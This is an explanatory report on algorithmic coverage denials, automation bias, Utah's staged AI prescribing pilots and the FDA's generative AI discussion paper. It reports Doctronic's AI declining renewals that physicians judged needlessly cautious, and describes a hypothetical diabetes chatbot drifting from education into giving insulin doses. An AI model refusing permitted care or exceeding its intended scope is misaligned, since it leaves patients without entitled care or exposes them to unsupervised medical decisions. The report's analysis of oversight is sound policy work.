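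The nursing home rate rose most sharply as naviHealth took over these requests, which suggests that naviHealth may have contributed to the rise. But the figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. They cover refusals to admit patients, while the best evidence of pressure on case managers concerns the length of stays. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not make decisions about admission, and that a company presentation suggesting otherwise was wrong.

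Denial rates can also be very high where nH Predict plays no part. In June 2024, UnitedHealthcare refused 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41 percent at 16 smaller insurers, according to a letter to the company from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). In the lawsuit over nH Predict, the court found on the evidence before it that the company does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation.

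PALTmed (2026) reports June 2024 figures from inspectors at the federal health department. The 19 insurers covered denied 12 percent of requests for skilled nursing. Patients or providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. According to the hospital association AHA, the contractor naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors.

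A reversal rate of 95 percent is alarming, but it doesn't measure how often denials are wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal may include records that the first reviewer never had. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17 percent, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99 percent, if every one was wrong. The same caution applies to the claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, which Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, found circulating again in September.

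The new figures cannot show how insurers responded to the subcommittee's report, because it came out in October 2024, four months after the inspectors' sample. The senators still read the figures as a sign that little had changed since the report.

### The lawsuits

No court has yet decided whether either company's software made the decisions that its doctors signed.

Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx in California and Connecticut. In March 2025 a judge let part of the California case go ahead but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). A third named plaintiff left the case in August 2026, when the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dismissed his claims, leaving two. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order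 to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give the two sides until March 2027 to argue whether the plaintiffs can represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

The case against UnitedHealth, which began in November 2023, concerns a promise in the company's coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) explains that federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state claims, but that the claims for breach of contract and of good faith survived because they depend on whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that nH Predict took the place of the people named in the contract, but not that it is inaccurate.

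That will depend on what happened inside naviHealth. In the March 2026 order, the court required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also turn over performance evaluations, going back to 2017, for the staff who recommend care, and records from its internal AI review board. It does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. This limit seems sensible, because the code would show how the tool makes its forecast but not whether anyone felt free to ignore it.

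In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their plans because they were paying partly for review by people. On this unusual theory of damages, even a member who was never denied coverage has lost money. UnitedHealth wants to raise a defense based on rates filed with regulators, but the plaintiffs say it is too late. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class status and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

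### Rules that require a human review

Under 42 CFR 422.101, as amended for 2024, a Medicare Advantage plan must base a decision about medical necessity on the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A separate rule, 42 CFR 422.566, requires a physician or another suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

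In a February 2024 memo to insurers, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services applied this to software like nH Predict. A plan may use an algorithm to help forecast a length of stay, but it may not end payment based on the forecast alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. If plans follow this rule, a case like Walter's should not happen again.

The states regulate much of the private insurance outside Medicare. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims when ProPublica published its findings, and a former insurance commissioner there doubted that a review lasting seconds could qualify. Maryland's regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. California has since gone further with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect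 in January 2025 and allows only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool," so Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an algorithm would probably not help it. However, state insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

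These rules specify who must decide, but not how much thought a decision requires. A medical director who signs denials in batches is still a licensed physician. To enforce the rules, regulators would need the records behind the PxDx story, such as whether the reviewer opened the file and for how long. The Senate report recommended expanding federal rules for insurers' review committees to prevent software from unduly influencing reviewers. In their July 2026 letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare what it had done about this since October 2025, and whether its policy still barred AI from making final denials.

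### Automation bias and loss of skill

Most clinicians have no target for agreeing with software, but they can still stop being an effective check on it. One cause is automation bias, as when a radiologist who could spot a faint shadow on a chest X-ray accepts the software's "normal" anyway. Another is loss of skill, where the radiologist no longer recognizes the shadow because the software has been finding such things first for years.

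Automation bias and loss of skill need different tests. Researchers can test for automation bias by giving radiologists some suggestions that the researchers know are wrong, then comparing the results with how the same radiologists do on similar cases without help. To test for loss of skill, they have to take the software away and compare the radiologists' performance with what it was before they started using it. A hospital that switched its software off for a week would learn something about its radiologists' skills but almost nothing about whether they defer to the software when it is on.

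Automation bias and loss of skill also need different remedies. The most obvious protection against automation bias is to have clinicians form a view before they see the software's answer, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did in part. This only works if radiologists can still read a mammogram well unaided, so a hospital that wants to keep this protection has to give its staff regular practice without the software.

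It can be hard to tell whether reviewers are deferring to a model or doing better work with its help. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. According to minutes obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reviews became faster and denials increased. The explanation given in the minutes is that the extra denials were based on evidence the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, since software can search a long record more thoroughly than a tired nurse can. The same results would also be expected if reviewers had started to treat a referral from the model as a hint to deny the request. There is no mention in the minutes of a test with planted errors, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

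The company's committee also discussed a second tool, which points reviewers to the relevant evidence in a patient's record and saved them six to ten minutes per request. Its designers tried to keep it advisory. According to the minutes, it was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial," and reviewers had to verify the evidence themselves. This is better than showing them a verdict. But reviewers still depend on the software to find the right pages, and they can't verify a page it leaves out.

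### Why the override rate can mislead

A hospital or insurer checking whether its reviewers are still paying attention will probably look first at the override rate, the share of outputs they reject. Suppose a system gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and reviewers reject only outputs that are wrong. If they are attentive and catch 60 percent of the errors, they will reject 300 outputs, an override rate of 3 percent. If their attention slips and they catch only 20 percent, they will reject 100, and the rate will fall to 1 percent.

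Rejections would fall by the same amount if the model improved. If a new version makes 167 errors and the reviewers still catch 60 percent of them, they will again reject about 100 outputs.

| | Errors by the system | Share caught | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, attentive reviewers | 500 | 60% | 3% | 200 |
| Original model, inattentive reviewers | 500 | 20% | 1% | 400 |
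| Better model, attentive reviewers | 167 | 60% | 1% | 67 |

The override rate here is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch, so the override rate alone isn't enough to determine either. A 1 percent override rate is compatible with 400 harmful mistakes or with 67, and a manager who sees only the rate may be satisfied with the reviewers' work in both cases.

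Real reviewers also reject some correct outputs, which makes override rates even harder to interpret. If the inattentive reviewers wrongly rejected 1 percent of the 9,500 correct outputs, they would add 95 overrides and nearly double their override rate without catching any more errors.

The two changes may well happen together. The better model is wrong in one case in 60 instead of one in 20, so reviewers have less reason to expect an error and may look less carefully. If they caught only 20 percent of its 167 errors, about 133 would get through, still fewer than the 200 that got past attentive reviewers of the original model. Patients could be safer overall even as the human check got worse, but reviewers would be poorly prepared if the model's accuracy later declined.

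To tell whether reviewers have become inattentive or the model has improved, an organization can draw a random sample of the outputs its reviewers accepted and have other experts judge them without seeing the earlier answers. In a sample of 500, the experts should find about 20 errors if the reviewers have become inattentive and about three if the model has improved. The organization can also insert cases with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, as long as it removes them before they affect a patient. Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample because people choose whether to file them.

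Human sign-off stops being a check if management has decided in advance how often people may disagree with the software. At naviHealth, a case manager who asked for extra days in effect overrode the forecast, and the 1 percent target limited how many extra days patients as a group could have. A low override rate under such a target measures how well employees are meeting the target.

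## Autonomy reviewed openly: retinal screening, insulin dosing and Utah's prescribing pilots

Cigna and UnitedHealth maintain that doctors, not software, decide when to deny coverage. Other companies have openly asked a regulator to let software act without a doctor. The FDA has allowed this for a diabetic eye disease test and for pumps that dose insulin, and Utah is trying it with prescriptions.

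### Retinal screening and insulin pumps

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with the disease need regular eye checks. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary clinic do the check. A staff member photographs the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. Nobody at the clinic has to interpret the images. The FDA authorized the software in 2018 through the De Novo route.

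The company asked for an autonomous role at the start, so the software's effective autonomy was close to 100 percent from its first day on sale and could hardly increase. A clinic could still use the test on patients it was not authorized for, but there was no human reader to quietly remove. The software also makes only one narrow decision, whether to refer the patient or test again later, and the specialist decides on treatment.

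Insulin pumps became autonomous in steps. Many people with diabetes need insulin to live, but too much of it can make them unconscious within hours. Early pumps delivered only what the user had programmed. Manufacturers then connected pumps to glucose sensors and gradually gave the software more to do:

1. Stop the insulin when glucose is too low.
2. Stop it when the software predicts that glucose will soon be too low.
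3. Raise and lower the background flow of insulin, while the user still requests doses for meals.
4. Give extra doses to correct high glucose.

The third step is riskier than the first two because software that can add insulin may give a sleeping user an overdose if the sensor wrongly reads high. When a sensor wrongly reads low, software that can only stop insulin leaves the user without it for a while, and glucose rises. A study showing that a pump stops insulin safely therefore does not show that it can add insulin safely. The FDA's rules on device changes applied to each step because manufacturers built each one into the pump's own software.

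Utah's pilots are also gradual, but the software's task stays the same and doctors check less of its work as more patients use it.

### What Utah allows

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can set aside state rules for one AI product for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. For prescribing, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

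The first clinical pilot went to Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and whether the medicine still works. If it approves the request, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it passes complicated cases to a physician.

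Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, lets an AI write initial prescriptions. Patients can pay $4.99 a month and up to have the AI assess their acne and prescribe for it, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits the AI to low-risk topical drugs, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and requires it to turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

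Nolla's AI makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's, but about much safer drugs. Doctronic's original list of about 190 drugs included blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Few of the 136 American prescribers surveyed for *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) wanted AI to refill or start prescriptions unsupervised. For patients without complex medical problems, 23.5 percent supported letting AI refill low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off. For new prescriptions, support was 5 percent or less, even for low-risk drugs. The sample may not be typical because the researchers recruited through email lists, but 86 percent of respondents already used AI at work, so most were familiar with it.

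### How the doctors' review shrinks

Each pilot has three stages. A physician first approves every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, then reviews prescriptions after they have been sent, and finally checks only a sample. The table includes a third company, Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Its figures come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

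| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

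The patient counts and weekly sample for Nolla come from Becker's. The state describes slightly different oversight, with two independent physicians approving each prescription in the first stage and a monthly sample of at least 10 percent in the last. It also requires "zero missed hard stops across hundreds of cases" before the second stage. A hard stop is a rule that blocks the AI from prescribing, for instance to a pregnant patient. It is unclear how 100 patients could supply hundreds of cases.

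The step from the first stage to the second matters most. During Doctronic's first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the rest to a physician. A physician also had to approve the recommended renewals, so the software's effective autonomy was zero. In the second stage, the same recommendations would go directly to the pharmacy, and effective autonomy would rise to 72 percent, not counting any renewals that pharmacists question. A doctor who reads the case afterwards can call the patient, but may be too late to prevent the first dose. The third stage would leave effective autonomy at 72 percent but make it less likely that anyone notices a mistake.

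The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected in a letter to the state that this design makes human review "episodic rather than continuous."

A physician's name remains on every prescription. In its answers to the public, the state describes this physician as an accountable practitioner and says the licensing standards for such physicians are "untouched." However, in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but a physician named on thousands of renewals they never see has little reason to fear losing their license.

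### Who decides, and what sends a system back

After reaching the required number of patients, Doctronic still needs the office's approval to enter the second stage, and Nolla has to apply to advance. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the renewal program. The office does consult clinicians when it reviews a proposal, and says several medical professionals examined Doctronic's plan before launch.

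In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and called for its immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the statement. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without a proper assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

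The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but not to the board's main worry about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing renewals. The office has since set up a working group with the board and now presents new proposals to it.

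The rules for returning a system to full physician review are stricter for Nolla than for Doctronic. Nolla must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. Its AI then stops prescribing alone, and physicians again review every case. Doctronic's agreement has no automatic return to full review. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. The office can also cancel the agreement at any time for any reason.

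The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to Nolla's protocol. The state would therefore need the company's consent to have a larger sample of cases reviewed, although refusing would be risky for the company because the state can end the pilot.

Neither patient counts nor agreement rates account for changes to the software. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update the AI regularly and feed clinical outcomes back into its training, but its agreement doesn't require the count to restart after an update. In principle, physicians could approve 250 patients' renewals by one version, and the state could then release a different version from their supervision.

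The state has tightened the Doctronic pilot since launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed removing flecainide from the list and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill. Any sign of bleeding would send the request to a physician, and all patients on blood thinners would need to see a physician at about 90 days. The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and limited claims to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Nolla's agreement bans such disclaimers from the start.

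The hardest question in the memorandum was whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected but not, for example, whether their kidneys have since begun to fail. The office accepted that such medical information matters most for chronic illness, which the pilot treats. But it required Doctronic only to encourage patients to share their records, because many people have no regular doctor and because pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics already renew prescriptions with limited information.

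The comparison with ordinary practice is fair. But the office also relied on physicians reviewing every renewal in the first stage, and that review will end if the pilot succeeds. The office should therefore have based its case for doing without records on the later stages.

### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other 9 percent, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In total, at least one physician found 97 percent of the recommended renewals appropriate.

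The 97 percent figure favors the software because a second physician reviewed only the disagreements, so the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. At 97 percent, Doctronic would pass the state's test for Nolla but fail the one for Legion, and at 91 percent it would fail both. Different thresholds may make sense because the companies handle different drugs, but an agreement with the state that sets no threshold leaves the state to decide afterwards what counts as good enough.

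Physicians thought the AI had been overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the company did so for exactly those cases, the AI would recommend renewal in about 81 percent of requests instead of 72. In the second stage, this would increase effective autonomy by nine percentage points without moving the pilot to a new stage. LaRocco and colleagues argue that an AI should act alone only when its confidence is above a set threshold, and that the company must first show that the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. Under that approach, a regulator could treat any change to the threshold as a change in autonomy.

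Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample, and the state has begun an independent review. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements it analyzed as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had left most of those measurements for later stages.

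The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the tool is safe for independent use. One reason is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys are failing and neither the AI nor the physician has a blood test showing this, both may approve the renewal, and it will count as an agreement.

### What 100 cases without an error can show

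If Nolla's physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, that may be only because those patients did not include a case the AI gets wrong.

If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that any one case is free of them is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* cases in a row are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

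The bound is about 3 percent for 100 cases and about 0.6 percent for 500. A system that made a serious error in 3 percent of cases would still have almost a 5 percent chance of handling 100 cases without one. Both bounds are upper limits on the plausible rate of serious errors, and the true rate may be lower.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every serious error. If they catch only 60 percent, like the attentive reviewers in the earlier example of override rates, the bounds are higher:

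| Cases with no error found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |

It also assumes that the cases are independent, that the error rate stays the same, and that later patients resemble the early ones. Each assumption could fail in Utah. One patient may renew five drugs at once, and one AI error about that patient's health could make all five renewals wrong. An update to the AI can change the error rate. The office warns that the people who choose to use the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways.

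A total can also include too few dangerous cases to show how often the system gets them wrong. If only ten of Doctronic's first 250 renewals were for blood thinners, and all ten were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for blood thinners would be 26 percent. The state has partly fixed this problem by requiring each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions before that group can advance. If all 250 are correct, the upper bound for that group falls to about 1.2 percent.

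Nolla's hard stops have the same weakness. If five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI blocks all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 percent. Waiting for enough patients with a hard stop, such as pregnancy, to apply would be slow and somewhat reckless. Testing the rules on hundreds of invented patients would be better, and the state does have independent firms stress-test the pilots' safeguards.

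Checking a small sample afterwards often misses rare errors. If a company issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are seriously wrong, a 10 percent sample has a 59 percent chance of missing all five. Complaints from patients and reports from pharmacists may reveal some of the errors sooner.

Patient counts are still a better basis for loosening oversight than a set date, and the numbers may be adequate for Nolla. An upper bound of 0.6 percent means that up to 60 of the next 10,000 patients could receive a seriously wrong prescription. Most of those patients might come to little harm if the drug were a skin cream, but 60 such errors with a blood thinner could cause several deaths. The state should decide what error rate it would accept for each group of drugs, ideally by comparison with doctors doing the same job, and then calculate how many cases it needs. To show that serious errors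 affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 cases without one.

### State permission and the FDA

States regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices. An AI that prescribes seems to fall into both categories, and nobody has settled whether the state or federal government has the final say.

Utah treats prescribing as medical practice. In the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement of the Doctronic pilot, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the senator who sponsored the underlying law described its principle as "doctor, not device." The state says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority. Both the Doctronic and Nolla agreements make the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs, so Utah has not decided whether either company needs permission.

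Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the renewal software meets the definition of a device under FDA guidance. The exemption for software that supports a professional's decisions probably would not cover the second stage, when no professional is involved before the prescription goes out. Doctronic has a better claim to the exemption in the first stage, when a physician reviews each renewal, but it planned from the beginning to remove that physician.

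The FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service, according to LaRocco and colleagues. Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the agency told the Associated Press it had authorized no AI chatbots, and that Doctronic would not say whether it had sought permission. Penn LDI notes that the agency had made no public comment on the pilot. A company cannot rely on that silence if the agency decides to act, as it could on a stated policy of enforcement discretion.

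The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill still in committee in Congress, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber with state approval. Penn LDI sees it as a sign that the law is at least unsettled until the bill passes. The bill's supporters could reply that Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm what was already legal.

If the FDA decided that Doctronic's software was a device, it could act against the company despite the Utah agreement, which sets aside only state rules. The move from the first stage to the second would then very likely need FDA review as well, since it removes the physician's check. Doctronic would need more evidence to support that change than a few hundred renewals that its own physicians had approved.

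## Generative AI devices and the FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has not decided whether the software that renews prescriptions in Utah is a medical device. But on August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI, software that composes new text or images in response to what a user types, says or uploads. One of the paper's examples is software that prescribes antibiotics by itself.

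The paper has no legal force. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it could carry out the ideas under its existing legal authority or would need new powers. The paper poses 26 questions, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments.

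Formal policy may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, such as authorizing the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had provided for them.

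### Why a conversation is hard to hold to an intended use

The hypothetical chest X-ray tool accepts one kind of input and looks for a dozen findings, so its maker can test it on a representative set of X-rays. A chatbot for people with diabetes is harder to test because it accepts any sentence and may answer the same question differently on different days. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as saying that it may be "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input." At a November 2024 meeting of the agency's advisory committee, FDA scientist Aldo Badano said that open-ended inputs and outputs also make it hard to define a product's intended use, RAPS reported.

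Generative software can go beyond its intended use by mistake. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's directorate of health, gives the example of a tool that adds a diagnosis nobody mentioned when it summarizes a conversation between a patient and a clinician. Software that diagnoses disease generally needs FDA review, but a tool that only does clerical work, such as summarizing a visit, may not.

The software can also drift there gradually. Suppose a woman asks a diabetes chatbot how long-acting insulin works, and it gives a general explanation. She says her glucose has been high every morning this week, and the chatbot replies that people in her position often need a little more insulin. She says she takes 20 units and asks what "a little more" would be, and it answers that many doctors would go to 22. Each reply could pass as education, but together they give her a specific dose to inject tonight.

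The X-ray tool gained autonomy when someone changed the software, the setup, the staffing or the law, or when radiologists gradually stopped looking. The chatbot goes from explaining to directing within ten minutes, while its code, label and user stay the same. Testing its answers individually could easily miss this shift. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is therefore looking at how to assess risk across realistic conversations.

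One group of proposed tests would check whether a device stays within its scope. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), these tests include attempts to trick the software, emotional manipulation and long conversations that wander off topic. A device would also fail if it refused too often, as a diabetes chatbot would if it wouldn't discuss insulin.

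Careful wording would not help the company much either. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA sees directiveness as a continuum, with an answer becoming more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should." Adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference. This seems right, since a woman with high glucose and a number in front of her at bedtime may not wait for an appointment.

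It is unclear whether this kind of drift would give the chatbot a new intended use under current law. Product design can be evidence of what a company intends, so a company whose chatbot regularly ends up giving doses would struggle to argue that it sells an educational tool. If the chatbot did so in one conversation in 10,000, the company could more plausibly call it a malfunction. The regulation on intended use sets no rate at which a repeated malfunction becomes an intended use.

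### The two axes

The FDA's proposed framework places each software function on a grid. The activity axis describes how independently the function acts, and the other axis describes how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. This table arranges the paper's examples by activity, using the accounts by Crowell & Moring and Innolitics:

| Activity | Example with less serious consequences | Example with more serious consequences |
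|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | A risk score for a future heart attack or stroke (severity not specified) | |
| Action-directing information | Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, or on adjusting long-acting insulin |
| Action supervised by a clinician | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke |
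| Fully autonomous action | The same prescription, with no clinician supervising | The same orders, with no clinician supervising |

Risk rises toward the bottom right. The severity axis matters because software that only gives advice can be more dangerous than software that acts. Wrong advice about chest pain could kill someone, while software that prescribes an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does little harm.

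The grid would make some increases in autonomy easier to see. If a company removed the clinician from a program that detects collapsed lungs, it could argue that the program's intended use was unchanged, but the program's position on the grid would have moved from informing someone to acting alone.

In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device regulation expert at a law firm, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management, which accounts for the probability and severity of harm. As software becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, and a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone.

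This is true only to the extent that the overseers catch mistakes. Suppose a program chooses the wrong drug for 2 percent of patients. Acting alone, it harms up to 20 patients in every 1,000. If a supervising clinician catches 60 percent of the errors, eight wrong prescriptions get through. If the clinician has become inattentive and catches only 20 percent, 16 get through, which makes the supervised program four-fifths as dangerous as the autonomous one even though the two are in different rows.

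The grid also classifies software by what it does, regardless of what a hospital requires its staff to do in response. Melissa Beebe's sepsis alert would count as information, even though her hospital's rules made her act on it. A manufacturer placing its alert on the grid before sale would have no way to know about such a rule.

### Users who cannot check the output

The FDA is considering whether to treat software for patients as riskier than the same software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognize a wrong answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency asks a similar question about generalists who use a tool in place of a specialist. The FDA relates this to the independent-review criterion in the exemption for decision-support software.

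Laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing pose the same problem, even for specialists. A doctor cannot tell by looking at a patient whether software has measured a potassium level correctly. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA may place these functions higher on the consequences axis, even though a measurement is not an instruction to act.

A user's inability to spot an error is an odd fit for the consequences axis. It makes harm more likely but no more severe, so in the ISO standard's terms it belongs with probability. The distinction matters in practice because a company could reduce the probability by having a qualified person check the result, but could do little about the severity.

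The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, objects to presuming that patient-facing software is riskier. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) contrasts a tool that collects information for a patient's next appointment with one that tells the patient to change a medication immediately. The Chamber wants the FDA to consider the whole path from an output to a clinical action, including how urgent the decision is, whether a human reviewer is involved, and how qualified that reviewer is.

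That is a better test than who is looking at the screen. But Cigna could also cite a reviewer's presence and qualifications to defend its PxDx denials, so the FDA would also need to know whether the reviewer has enough time and freedom to disagree.

When software decides how urgently a patient needs care, the FDA proposes to count both underestimates and overestimates as harms, and the Chamber agrees. A patient with a heart attack may die if the software fails to send them to the hospital. Software that sends everyone with chest discomfort there fills emergency departments, frightens people and eventually leads them to ignore its advice.

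### Where the lines fall

The Chamber supports the general idea of two axes but complains that the FDA has not explained how to place a device on either one. It agrees with the FDA that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive, but wants to know what would make an output non-directive. It argues that without clear criteria and worked examples, companies could describe similar products differently and reviewers would have no common standard.

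It also raises a concern about cliffs, where a small difference in how a company describes its device leads to much heavier requirements. Companies would then design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. The concern is reasonable, since a chatbot could stop just short of stating a dose and leave the patient to do the final arithmetic, which would make it look less directive but hardly any safer. Requirements that increase gradually would remove much of this incentive, although a regulator would still have to decide at some point whether a company must file.

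The Chamber argues that the statute determines a device's class and route to market, and that the grid should only inform how much evidence and monitoring the FDA expects. Covington's lawyers found it unclear how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, and whether a given function is a device at all.

If the FDA accepted the Chamber's position, a move from supervised to autonomous action would not automatically require a new filing, but the ordinary tests for device changes would very likely still require one. The grid would be most useful where the results of those tests are open to dispute, such as for a chatbot whose answers become slightly more specific with each update.

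### UpDoc, a cleared product that talks

Innolitics, a consulting firm that helps companies get devices through FDA review, reports that the agency cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route on December 23, 2025 (K253281). But after the discussion paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

The clearance is probably real, since anyone could check a submission number and an exact date. The two reports more likely differ over what counts as using generative AI. Innolitics describes UpDoc as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside." On this account, the language model talks with the patient, a fixed set of rules produces the medical result, and a clinician supervises. Someone who regards the rules as the medical device and the language model as its interface could say that no regulated device relies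 on generative AI. That view would also make sense of the FDA's statement to the Associated Press that it had authorized no AI chatbots. MedTech Dive's sentence would also be true if UpDoc had been cleared but was not yet on sale.

Innolitics cites UpDoc as proof that a "narrow, clinician-supervised LLM function" can obtain clearance. The fairest conclusion is that the FDA has cleared a product that contains a language model, without setting a precedent for letting one make medical decisions.

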